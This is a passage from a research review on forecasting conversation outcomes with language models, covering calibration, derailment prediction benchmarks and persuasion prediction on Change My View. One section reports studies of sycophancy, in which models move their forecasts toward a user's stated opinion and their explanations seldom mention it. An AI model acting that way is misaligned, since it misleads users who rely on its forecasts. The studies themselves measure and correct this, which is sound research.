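| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill score | Brier score after correction | Skill score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated number | 0.218 | 3.8% | 0.207 | 8.5% |
| Llama-2 70B, stated number | 0.220 | 2.7% | 0.221 | 2.3% |
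| Llama-2 70B, probability of "yes" | 0.661 | −182% | 0.231 | −2.0% |

GPT-4 did best, but its forecasts explained less than a tenth of the variance in the outcomes. We can't tell how much better anyone could have done, because the researchers didn't test people on the same conversations. They mention improvements of up to 9% over prior knowledge, but that figure compares GPT-4 with a deliberately wrong average. Without the correction, even a wrong average in the prompt improved GPT-4's Brier score, from 0.238 with no average to 0.227.

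Llama-2's uncorrected "yes" probabilities were much worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25. Training made this method the best one for familiar kinds of conversation. After training on the larger of two sets of conversations, the 7B model scored 0.196 on new conversations from the same datasets, about 11% lower than the score for the 70B model's stated forecasts. On datasets it hadn't trained on, its advantage shrank to about 4% when labelled conversations were available for the correction. Without them, and with a wrong average in the prompt, the two models scored about the same.

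Stated forecasts sometimes did better on unfamiliar conversations. On the hardest test, where the new datasets differed most from the training data, the 7B model's stated forecasts beat the 70B model's by 4.5%, while its token-based forecasts did 6.9% worse. On the easiest test, the result was reversed. A developer with labelled conversations from the relevant forum would have done better to train the token-based method, but without such data the choice was less clear.

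### Do language models expect conversations to go too well?

GPT-4 also underestimated the probability of bad emotional outcomes (personal attacks, unhappy speakers and refusals to donate) by about 11 percentage points on average, and Llama-2 70B by about 6. Across all outcomes, both models were only about one point too low. If attacks followed in 40% of a group of conversations, an error the size of GPT-4's would give an average forecast of 29%, and a moderator using a fixed threshold would miss some of the attacks.

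Sicilia and colleagues suggest that preference training causes this. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the ones they prefer. People may dislike answers that predict conflict, so the model may learn to avoid them. But the study didn't compare models before and after preference training. Llama-2 7B also fits the explanation poorly, because Meta had trained it on preferences too, yet it underestimated the bad outcomes by only 0.4 points.

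Later evidence is mixed. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that group chats written by language models were more positive than real ones and largely free of conflict, which could distort any forecast made by simulating the next replies. But *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that the model Qwen3.5 was almost equally optimistic about the quality of research proposals with and without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The optimism therefore probably didn't come from that training alone.

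Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism in 16 models by asking each one for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. Their measure is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

with both probabilities in percent. They count a positive skew as optimism and found it in 14 models. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But the formula is the same as adding the two probabilities and subtracting 100, so it treats success and failure alike. A model that gives each a 60% chance has a skew of +20, although it favours neither. The results therefore show that most models give high probabilities to whatever the question asks about, which is different from expecting good outcomes.

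This still matters for conversation forecasts because the result can depend on which question the developer asks. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that Ana and Ben's discussion will derail and a 60% chance that it will stay civil. The two answers imply a 60% and a 40% chance of derailment, and averaging them gives 50%. Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. The skew rose in all four Llama models and fell in all five Qwen models, so this training can change stated probabilities a lot, in either direction.

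### When the user has already given an opinion

A user who asks for a forecast may already have a view, and a sycophantic model tends to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) tested whether a user's view changes the forecast. Four models predicted the outcomes of unfinished conversations, with and without a suggestion from the user like "I think the answer is x, but I'm curious to hear your thoughts".

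Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points for Qwen2 72B, the least affected model, and by 45 for Llama 3.1 8B. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 18 to 42 points. On factual questions, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 points for the models tested. The researchers suspect that suggestions sway models more when they forecast conversations because the outcomes are uncertain even to someone who has read everything so far.

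When users added that they were only about 20% sure, the two larger models did slightly better, but wrong suggestions still lowered their scores by 17 and 35 points. The explanations gave users little warning, because only 1.5% of those the researchers examined mentioned the suggestion.

The researchers also used Brier scores to measure how well the models' confidence predicted whether their answers were right. These scores improved when every suggestion was wrong, probably because the models then made mistakes so consistently that their errors were easy to predict. To account for such effects, the researchers let the correction depend on whether the user had made a suggestion and how confident the user was. This raised the skill score for token probabilities from −0.6% to 5.0% when users' confidence was itself calibrated, but the gain was negligible when it wasn't.

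However, a forecast can change after a user gives an opinion without being sycophantic. If Ana says she expects Ben to attack her, she may know something about Ben that isn't in the transcript. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two explanations in *BASIL*. They gave each model a piece of new evidence and asked for the probability of an outcome, using three versions of the prompt. One contained no opinion, one said that a named third person expected the outcome, and one said that the user did. If the forecast rises more for the user than for the third person, the extra rise suggests sycophancy.

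They also checked whether the models changed their forecasts by the right amount. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an outcome X after evidence E as

P(X | E) = P(E | X)P(X) / [P(E | X)P(X) + P(E | not X)(1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model puts the chance of an attack at 0.30 and then reads that Ben has deleted Ana's paragraph. It estimates that this would happen in 60% of conversations that end in an attack and 20% of those that don't. Bayes' rule gives 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14) = 0.56. A new forecast of 0.75 would be too large a change, and 0.40 too small. This tests whether the model's estimates are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate.

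Atwell and colleagues combined conversation forecasts with judgements about morality and about what is acceptable in different cultures, so their main figures don't describe conversations alone. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are closed, meaning their weights are unreleased. Even with no opinion in the prompt, these models' forecasts typically differed from the values given by Bayes' rule by about 20 and 27 percentage points, respectively. Adding the user's opinion raised the log-odds by an average of 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.15 for Haiku. Shifts of this size would raise a forecast of 0.56 to about 0.66 and 0.60. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift also appeared when the opinion belonged to a third person, so it was mainly a response to the prompt containing an opinion, whoever held it.

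The user's opinion made the model's forecast less accurate when it was already too high, but happened to make it more accurate when it had risen too little in response to the evidence. Training the smallest Llama model to follow Bayes' rule reduced the total shift from 1.16 to between 0.70 and 0.78, which was still larger than GPT-4o-mini's.

### How well calibrated are newer models?

Tests from 2026 on other subjects show errors in both directions:

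- **Cancer trials.** In the study of trial completion, the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude to 71% for GPT-5.5, while 75% of the trials were completed.
- **Football.** *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found four models underconfident, as their favourites won more often than they predicted.
- **Finding answers in documents.** *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol was usually about 98% confident but right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.
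- **Mathematics.** In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average chance of 62% of settling open conjectures and settled 10% of them. It still gave a solved problem a higher number than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

The direction of the error varies so much that a temperature and bias chosen for one task could make forecasts worse on another. Developers therefore need labelled conversations from the setting where they plan to use the model.

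Freeborn and colleagues did this for Change My View, using two Llama 3.1 models from 2024. The models read part of each discussion and forecast whether it would lead to a delta. Correction lowered the larger model's Brier score from 0.312 to 0.238 and the smaller one's from 0.282 to 0.236. Both were still 2 to 3% worse than the reference forecast. The correction fixed most of the overall error in the models' forecasts, but it couldn't make them better at identifying which discussions were more likely to change someone's mind.

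## Predicting whether a discussion will turn hostile

Since 2018, researchers have tried to predict which discussions will end in a personal attack. They test their forecasting systems on recorded conversations, so the results show how accurate the forecasts are when no one acts on them.

### From politeness to language models

In 2018, Zhang, Chang and colleagues used signs of politeness to predict whether a Wikipedia discussion would end in an attack, based only on the first comment and first reply. These signs included greetings, thanks, hedges and blunt questions. Given two discussions from the same talk page, one of which ended in an attack, their best model identified the right one about 65% of the time, compared with about 72% for people.

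CRAFT, which Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil introduced in 2019, was the first model to update its forecast after every comment. One neural network turns each comment into a list of numbers, and a second processes these lists in order, updating a summary of the conversation as it goes. The researchers first trained CRAFT to predict the next reply in a large collection of unlabelled conversations. They then replaced the part that generates replies with one that estimates the probability of an attack, and trained it on the labelled conversations.

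Most later forecasters start from a language model already trained on a much larger and more general body of text. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, for example, used Google's BERT. For several years it was hard to tell how much these changes helped, because research groups tested their models in different ways, and the same model could get quite different scores in different papers.

### Thirteen models on the same test

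Tran and colleagues addressed this by testing 13 models with the same procedure. The table shows the results for five of them on Change My View. Half of the conversations end in an attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Recall is the share of conversations with an attack in which the model raised an alert beforehand.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Mean horizon (comments) | Recovery (points) |
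|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 | +1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | +1.8 |

Gemma2, Google's open 9-billion-parameter model, scored highest. Only the four generative models reached 70%. The gap between CRAFT and Gemma2 was smaller on the Wikipedia conversations, where CRAFT scored 64.8% and Gemma2 scored 69.2%.

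The horizon is the number of comments between the alert and the attack. If a model raises an alert after Ben's fourth comment and the attack comes in the seventh, the horizon is three. The average horizon covers only the attacks that the model caught. A long horizon gives a moderator more time, but it can also mean that the model raises alerts too easily. A program that alerted after every opening comment would have the longest possible horizon. CRAFT has the longest horizon in the table, and it raised false alarms in more than half of the calm conversations.

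Accuracy, recall and the false positive rate all ignore whatever the model forecasts after its first alert. Tran and colleagues added a measure called recovery to fill this gap. A recovery happens when a model raises an alert but its forecast is back below the threshold by the end of the conversation. It is correct if the conversation stayed civil and incorrect if an attack followed:

recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) / number of conversations

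Gemma2 made correct recoveries in 8.4% of conversations and incorrect ones in 6.6%, so its score is +1.8 points. Judging it by its last forecast, instead of by whether it ever raised an alert, would raise its accuracy by the same amount, from 71.0% to 72.8%, because correct recoveries withdraw false alerts and incorrect recoveries withdraw valid ones.

The researchers also tested Gemma2 with only the latest comment visible at each step. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.7%, but its recovery score fell from +1.8 to −4.7. Apparently, a model can get most of its accuracy from how heated the latest comment is, and needs the earlier comments mainly to detect whether tension has eased.

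These models also tend to overestimate the risk in the middle of a conversation. Tran and colleagues chose the alert threshold that gave each model the best accuracy on a separate set of conversations. Among the six best models, each trained five times, 28 of the 30 thresholds were above 0.5, and the average was 0.65. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Gemma2's accuracy would have been only 67.4%. They attribute this overestimation to training only on the point just before the last comment, which teaches the models little about tense moments that people later got over.

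A raw forecast of 0.60 from such a model is therefore not good evidence of a 60% chance of an attack, and the benchmark doesn't test calibration.

### What the alerts would be worth on a live forum

Most alerts can be wrong on a forum where attacks are rare, as the earlier example of a balanced dataset showed. Gemma2 would have the same problem. It has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 34%, so if 5% of 1,000 threads derailed, it would raise 38 correct alerts and 323 false ones, and only about one alert in ten would be correct.

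A thread with an alert has about a 10.5% chance of ending in an attack, compared with about 2% (12 in 639) for a thread without one, so a moderator could use the alerts to decide which threads to read first. But if the forum warned the speakers at every alert, about nine in ten warnings would be wrong. To make half of the alerts correct without missing more attacks, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 34% to 4%.

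The real false positive rate could be lower, because the dataset's calm conversations may be more heated than ordinary ones. But Kim and colleagues cite a user study of ConvoWizard, a tool that shows people forecasts as they write, in which 62% said false alarms were common.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) measured how much harder it is to forecast an attack than to spot one. BART, a fairly small language model, classified 95.5% of Wikipedia conversations correctly when it read them in full, but only 65.4% without the last comment. The researchers therefore had a language model write the missing part.

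They first trained Mistral 7B on real discussions, because language models rarely wrote offensive comments without this training. Given an unfinished conversation, Mistral writes five possible continuations. A second model reads the conversation with each continuation attached and decides whether it derails. The majority verdict is the forecast. For example, if three of the five replies to Ana contain an insult, the forecast is an attack. One could also use the share of continuations that derail as a probability, here 0.6, but with five samples it could take only six values.

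Simulation raised Mistral's accuracy on Wikipedia from 64.5% to 71.4%, and BART's from 65.4% to 69.2%. Mistral also improved from 90.4% to 93.1% on four-comment excerpts from Change My View. These excerpts are easier to tell apart than most discussions because each ends with either a personal attack or a reply that changed the poster's mind, and none ends with an ordinary irritable reply.

The main Wikipedia test also reveals when the conversation ends, because the model reads every comment except the last and predicts whether that one is an attack. A forecaster in a live discussion doesn't have that information, and each new estimate it makes is another chance to raise a false alarm.

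When the researchers gave the models only the first four comments and let them write until the conversation seemed finished, simulation raised accuracy by less than a point, to 62.5% and 64.9%. With only the first two comments, no method did better than 56.4%, and simulation made Mistral slightly worse. Kim and colleagues later tried a version that had to forecast after every comment on Change My View. Averaging the forecasts over simulated replies gave 70.2% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for the same model without simulation. Simulated replies were more useful for deciding when to wait.

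### How people decide when to raise an alert

The people in the 2018 study compared the openings of two conversations. Kim and colleagues instead made a game in which nine student volunteers read conversations from Change My View one comment at a time. After each comment, a player could either reveal the next one or guess that the conversation would go awry. To score, players had to make that guess before the attack appeared, or reach the end of a conversation that stayed civil.

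Each player had four practice conversations and then two rounds of ten, half of which ended in an attack. Players learned after each conversation whether they were right, and could compare scores after each round. Both rounds used the same 84 conversations, assigned differently so that no player saw the same one twice.

In the first round, the players were right 62% of the time and raised false alarms in 24.4% of the calm conversations. In the second, they were right 70% of the time, about as often as Gemma2, and their false alarm rate fell to 15.6%. Gemma2's false alarm rate on the same conversations was 36.2%. But the players also missed more attacks than Gemma2, catching only 55.6% even in the second round.

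This is a small experiment. The players' 15.6% false-alarm rate comes from 7 false alarms in 45 readings of calm conversations, so their long-run rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 29%. Even the top of that range is below Gemma2's rate.

Kim and colleagues found that Gemma2's estimate averaged 0.61 when players raised an alert, lower than the 0.72 at which Gemma2 raised its own, so the players weren't simply waiting for stronger signs of trouble. Gemma2's estimate fell with the next comment after 61% of its own alerts, but after only 24% of the players' alerts. The players seem to have sensed when an argument was about to cool down, and waited.

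### A rule for waiting

Kim and colleagues then gave Gemma2 a way to do something similar. When its estimate passes the usual threshold, a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes ten possible next replies. Gemma2 makes a new estimate for each one, and the system counts how many bring the estimate back to the threshold or below. It raises an alert only if

p > T and c ≤ 7

where p is the current estimate, T is the threshold and c is the number of calm replies. If eight or more of the ten replies are calm, the system waits for the next real comment and repeats the check if the estimate is still too high.

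In one thread about age gaps in relationships, a user pointedly asks another whether they think nobody should be allowed to call a celebrity creepy. The estimated probability of hostility rises to 0.65, but nine of the ten simulated replies are calm, so the system waits. The question turns out to be sincere. The estimate falls to 0.50 with the next comment, and the thread stays civil.

Another thread, about God and human suffering, shows how waiting can go wrong. One user tells another that their comment contributes nothing, and again the estimate is 0.65 and nine simulated replies are calm. The real reply is sarcastic, unlike any of the simulated ones. Gemma2 misses the sarcasm, and its estimate falls to 0.47 and never passes the threshold again. The thread ends with a comment that moderators removed.

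Over the whole test set, the rule lowered the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7%, but it also lowered recall from 76.1% to 68.4%, so accuracy stayed at 70.9%. The horizon hardly changed. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how common attacks are. On the imaginary forum where 5% of threads derail, it would prevent about 72 false alarms in every 1,000 threads and miss about four more attacks.

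| Forecaster | Recall | False positive rate | Share of alerts that are correct if 5% of threads derail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 81.1% | 55.5% | 7% |
| Gemma2 9B | 76.1% | 34.3% | 10% |
| Gemma2 9B with the waiting rule | 68.4% | 26.7% | 12% |
| People, second round | 55.6% | 15.6% | 16% |

A simpler way to get fewer false alarms is to raise the threshold. To see whether the waiting rule does any better, Kim and colleagues looked for the threshold that would give Gemma2 the same false positive rate of 26.7%. They chose it on the test conversations themselves, an advantage that no real system would have. That threshold gave a recall of 66.8%, compared with 68.4% for the waiting rule. Raising the threshold can therefore achieve most of the drop in false alarms without any simulation, while the waiting rule catches slightly more attacks at the same false positive rate. Recall was higher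 with the rule at all nine settings the researchers tried. Waiting at random moments did worse, with an accuracy of 69.4% and a false positive rate of 30.2%.

The rule helped less on Wikipedia, where the false positive rate fell only from 36.7% to 35.3% and a well-chosen threshold did better. This is unsurprising because the dataset contains few arguments that heated up and then cooled.

On Change My View, Gemma2's estimate fell with the next comment 83.5% of the time when the system waited, compared with 55.3% after its ordinary alerts. The wording of the real replies fits this. Replies after a wait more often contained phrases like "would argue that" or "would you say", while replies after an alert more often contained "people like you" or "you sound like". But the estimate is only Gemma2's prediction, and in the thread about God it fell while the argument got worse.

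### Prompting a model without training it

All of these forecasters learned from thousands of labelled conversations. In *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?*, Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett (2025) tested whether a general-purpose model could predict derailment from a prompt alone. After each comment, they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other models whether the conversation would derail. Some prompts contained no examples, and others up to 200.

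Their main measure was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alerts that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o had the highest F1 on Wikipedia, at 73.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest on Change My View, at 71.7%. Both scored slightly higher than the best specialized models in the comparison and raised their alerts earlier. But a forecaster can raise too many alerts and still get a fairly high F1. When half of the conversations derail, a program that always raises an alert has 50% precision and 100% recall, so its F1 is 66.7%.

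The two models raised many alerts. They were 68.3% and 64.7% accurate and, by calculation from the published figures, raised false alarms in about 50% and 60% of the calm conversations. At Claude's rates, only about one alert in fourteen would be correct on a forum where 5% of threads derail. Olpadkar and colleagues found that the models often mistook passionate but civil debates for hostile ones. The models also missed arguments that began politely and slowly turned hostile.

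Zhang, McKeown and Muresan found that GPT-4o also predicted too many attacks. It predicted one in 73.6% of their Wikipedia conversations, but only half derailed. When Sicilia and colleagues asked the older GPT-4 for probabilities, it underestimated bad outcomes. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it isn't clear which caused the opposite results.

The yes-or-no answer may be part of the problem. If a model outputs only "true" or "false", developers can't raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms. A better threshold improved Gemma2's accuracy by 3.6 points, and a prompted model that output probabilities might improve by a similar amount.

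### Summarizing GitHub arguments

Imran and colleagues used two prompts to get probabilities from a model in their study of GitHub. They first had the model summarize how the participants were treating each other, including their aims, their changes of tone and anything that raised the tension, but leaving out the code and the technical arguments. They then gave the model only this summary and had it estimate the probability that the thread would turn toxic.

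With an alert threshold of 0.3, the open model Qwen2.5 32B flagged 137 of the 159 toxic threads and only 8 of the 207 calm ones. Its F1 was 0.901, compared with at most 0.580 for CRAFT. The researchers then tested the method on 308 GitHub threads that another team had collected, 65 of them toxic. F1 fell to 0.797, with about 18 false alarms in the 243 calm threads. If the rates from this second test held on a forum where 5% of threads turn toxic, more than a third of the alerts would be correct, a far higher share than for Gemma2 on Change My View.

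However, Qwen had an easier task. It made one forecast per thread, while Gemma2 made one after every comment and could raise a false alarm each time. The researchers cut each toxic thread just before its first toxic comment, but the calm threads had no such comment, so Qwen apparently read them to the end, including any friendly resolution. The main dataset, unlike the outside one, also excluded threads that turned toxic without warning. The threads were public, and the researchers note that the models may have seen some of them during their original training.

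The threshold also mattered a great deal. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.3, Qwen's F1 on the main dataset would have been 0.644, because the model would have missed more than half of the toxic threads.

Imran and colleagues marked the comment where each toxic thread began to go wrong. The first toxic comment typically came three comments later, which suggests how much warning a forecaster could give. It came within a day in 64% of threads but took more than a week in a quarter. The early signs were mostly frustration and impatience, often over a tool that didn't work, and insults were rare until later. Tracking the tone was the most useful part of the summary, and F1 fell from 0.901 to 0.831 without it.

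Fu and Ollagnier (2026) also forecast derailment from summaries. In *A Theoretically Grounded Approach to Summarizing Conversation Dynamics for Forecasting the Derailment*, they based the summaries on a systematic scheme for annotating what speakers are doing with their words. On one dataset, this improved performance by 6.47% over a strong baseline.

### Moving to another community

A small forum may not have enough labelled conversations to train its own forecaster, so one trained on another site's conversations would be useful. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, trained models on Wikipedia, Change My View or GitHub and tested them on the other two. The table shows how RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, did on Change My View after training on each of the three.

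| Trained on | Ranking score | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change My View | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| Wikipedia | 61.1 | 49.1 |
| GitHub | 56.3 | 34.5 |
| Random forecasts | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The ranking score measures whether the model gives higher forecasts to the conversations that derail. It averages precision over all possible thresholds, so it doesn't depend on choosing a good one. Macro-F1, which does, is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting the conversations that derail and one for spotting those that stay calm. Both columns average the results for training sets of several sizes.

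A model trained on one forum can still rank another forum's conversations better than chance, but its threshold for predicting hostility may be useless there. The model trained on GitHub has a macro-F1 of 34.5, which is worse than random. Giving every conversation in a balanced dataset the same label would score 33.3, so the old threshold must have given nearly all of the conversations the same label. Choosing a new threshold requires some labelled conversations from the new forum, though probably far fewer than training a model would. The comparison also reflects the amount of training data, because the GitHub set has only 538 training conversations and Change My View has 11,802.

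Yuan and colleagues tried to make the ranking itself carry over better between sites. People complain, accuse, apologize and concede on every site, even though the topics differ. The researchers had a large language model label every training sentence with such actions, called speech acts, according to how a listener would take it. For example, a sarcastic "you're right" counts as disagreeing and criticizing. They then trained the forecaster to predict these labels as well as the outcome. The trained forecaster needs only the text of the conversation.

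The labels helped most when models were trained on one community and tested on a very different one. For models trained on Wikipedia and tested on GitHub, they raised the ranking score from 41.6 to 56.6. Random forecasts would score 23.3 on GitHub because fewer of its conversations derail. The labels also helped when there was little training data. But with all 11,802 conversations from Change My View, a plain RoBERTa did slightly better without them.

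### Untested models

The newest proprietary models with published results on these datasets appear to be GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Gemma2 is from the same year and is small enough to run on a single graphics card. Nobody seems to have published a test of a current frontier model on this task, either prompted or trained. The 71% accuracy is therefore the best result from small, older models in a realistic test, and is weak evidence of what is possible now. A more capable model might avoid many of their mistakes, such as missing sarcasm or confusing passion with hostility.

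The human results don't set an upper limit either, because the nine students who played had spent less than half an hour on the game and were still improving when it ended.

Some errors will remain however good the models get. If moderators missed an attack in one out of every ten conversations labelled calm, a perfect forecaster would seem to have a false positive rate of 10%. The outcome may also depend on things that aren't in the transcript, such as whether a participant is having a bad day.

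A fair test of a current model would need new conversations, because the old ones have been public for years and the model may have learned how they ended. It would also need calm and hostile threads in their usual proportions, a forecast after every comment, and a check of whether the probabilities are calibrated.

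## Predicting whether someone will change their mind

Many tests of whether persuasion can be predicted use the Change My View discussions that Tan and colleagues collected. In their main test, a program received two replies to the same post, similar in vocabulary, and had to pick the one that earned a delta, the mark given to a reply that changed someone's view. Random guessing would be right half the time.

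People often confuse three different tasks: judging which of two arguments is stronger, forecasting how one person will respond, and estimating how far a message would shift a group's views on average. Judging the stronger argument depends mainly on the arguments, while forecasting a person's response also depends on who they are and what else they have read. For example, a reader may agree that an argument is strong but not change their mind because they have heard it many times before. A model can be good at one task and poor at another.

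### Picking the winning reply

Tan and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a text and turns the total into a probability. They trained it on 3,456 pairs of replies and tested it on 807 pairs from later discussions. Choosing the longer reply was right about 60% of the time. Measures of how much vocabulary a reply shared with the original post raised this to 65.1%.

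The winning replies tended to share fewer content words with the post, which suggests that they brought in something new. They also contained more links and calmer language. The researchers don't claim that any of these features changed anyone's mind. But the shared-vocabulary measures were still about 64% accurate in the test with replies of equal length, so their accuracy didn't depend on length.

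The program's accuracy rose to about 71% when it could read everything the challenger wrote in the exchange, although predictions based on length alone were then 66% accurate. A long exchange may just mean that the poster was interested enough to keep answering, which a forecaster couldn't know at the start.

Language models with no training on the task have done no better. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) asked three such models which reply was more persuasive. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4 mini on 800 of the 807 test pairs.

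| Method | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the longer reply | about 60% | Tan and colleagues |
| Shared vocabulary | 65.1% | Tan and colleagues |
| Gemma2 9B, untrained | 56.9% | Hoang and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x7B, untrained | 61.7% | Hoang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 64.9% | Hoang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 mini, untrained | 56.9% | Arnaudo and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 mini's ratings of 29 features, with logistic regression | 62.6% | Arnaudo and colleagues |
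| The 2016 features, retrained on 400 pairs | 63.8% | Arnaudo and colleagues |

With 800 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points, so the last two rows are effectively tied. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and a larger current one might do better.

To find the 29 features, Arnaudo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare 6,000 pairs of exchanges and describe how they differed. A larger model then grouped the descriptions into features such as "concrete illustrations" and "confrontational tone". Features about evidence and examples were more strongly linked to success than those about tone. The method doesn't predict better than the older word counts, but it produces a list of reasons that people can read.

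Hoang and colleagues also report accuracies of 73% to 83% for a combined method, in which a language model rated each reply on qualities such as how interesting it was, and a second program predicted the winner from the ratings. These figures may be too high. The researchers describe giving the model each pair with one comment labelled positive and the other negative. If those labels were in the prompt, they could have led the model to rate the winners higher. Gemma2 was the worst of the three models at picking winners directly but produced the most useful ratings, which is also suspicious.

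A delta depends not only on the argument but also on when the reply arrived and what the poster had already considered, so even a perfect judge of arguments would sometimes pick a reply that didn't earn one. Accuracies near 65% therefore don't necessarily mean that the models judge arguments poorly.

### Forecasting one poster's response

Tan and colleagues also tried to predict from the original post alone whether its author would change their mind. They used only posts with at least ten challengers, about 70% of which ended without a delta. People who compared two posts did no better than chance. Given a random post whose author changed their mind and another whose author didn't, the best program scored the first higher 54% of the time (an AUC of 0.54), compared with 50% for guessing.

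The original post held a few weak clues. Posters who wrote "I" were more open to persuasion than those who wrote "we", and words like "nothing" and "wrong" were signs of resistance. The exchange after the post was more informative. A challenger's chances rose with a little back-and-forth, then fell sharply as it continued. None of the 129 challengers who wrote six or more replies to the poster in one exchange earned a delta.

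Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight language models a post and a single reply, and asked whether the reply would change the poster's view. The replies came from 3,016 pairs, each with one successful reply and one unsuccessful one, but the models judged each reply separately. This is harder than choosing from a pair, because a model has to decide how persuasive a reply must be to succeed.

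The researchers measured agreement between the models and the posters with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each one answers yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when one answer is rare. If only 10% of replies earned a delta, a program that always answered no would be right 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

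The eight models' kappas ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies in this dataset earned a delta, so chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.5 for every model, and these kappas correspond to accuracies of 54% and 59%.

The models made very different mistakes. GLM-4.7 missed 62% of the replies that had changed the poster's view, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly predicted a change for 75% of those that hadn't. Their overall error rates were nearly the same. The models' answers also matched each other considerably more than they matched the posters' judgments, so combining them would probably not help much.

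Chen and colleagues then compared the features that predicted a real delta with those that predicted a yes from a model. Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to get both. The clearest difference was that replies using different words from the post were more likely to earn a delta, as in the 2016 study, but less likely to get a yes from the models. Confident wording made a delta slightly more likely and had no clear effect on the models' answers. Compared with the posters, the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

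Two of the other comparisons are weaker. Chen and colleagues describe the models as more responsive than people to formatting such as bullet points, but the estimated effects were almost identical. Only the models' effect was statistically significant, but there were eight times as many model judgements as human ones. They also report that long posts made the models more resistant than people. But every post in the dataset appears equally often with a successful reply and an unsuccessful one, so the data can't show how post length affects people.

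All eight models expected fewer changes of mind when they judged the exchange as an observer than when they played the part of the poster. A developer could therefore get a different forecast from the same model by rewording the question to give it a different role.

Freeborn and colleagues came closer to live forecasting, because their models read threads that stopped at a random turn. Even after correction, these forecasts were slightly worse than the reference forecast. The larger model's F1 of 0.776 may be no better than the score from predicting a delta every time. If the reference was the average outcome, the published scores imply that about 64% of the threads led to a delta, so always predicting one would give an F1 of 0.78.

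Labelling the speakers' tactics improved the forecasts. Conceding a point was the strongest sign that a delta would follow, and showing empathy was also a good sign. Challenging the poster's assumptions and changing the subject were bad signs. But people may concede points because a discussion is already going well, so telling challengers to concede more might not earn them more deltas.

### Do the models remember who won?

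If a language model remembers from its training which replies earned deltas, its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it would predict the outcome of a new conversation.

Arnaudo and colleagues tested this with 1,600 exchanges, half of which had earned a delta. They removed identifying details and asked GPT-5.4 mini whether each reply had changed the poster's view. In one prompt, they didn't name the source. In the other, they said the text came from Change My View and explained how deltas work, which should make a remembered outcome easier to retrieve. The model was right 53.6% of the time with both prompts.

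The low accuracy is better evidence against memorization than the lack of a difference. Both prompts contained the same text, so a model that recognized the discussion might have remembered the outcome either way. But a model that remembered some outcomes and guessed the rest at random would have an accuracy of

accuracy = 0.5 + m/2

where m is the share it remembered. An accuracy of 53.6% would mean that it remembered about 7%. Larger models can memorize more, so this result doesn't clear them.

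When the forum wasn't named, the model usually predicted that nobody would change their mind, so it was right on 69.4% of the unsuccessful replies but only 37.9% of the successful ones. Naming the forum made it predict more changes of mind, which corrected some of these errors but introduced about as many new ones.

### Following persuasion turn by turn

A single yes or no doesn't show when someone changed their mind. One way to find out is to use a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. As the model processes a transcript, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

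p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

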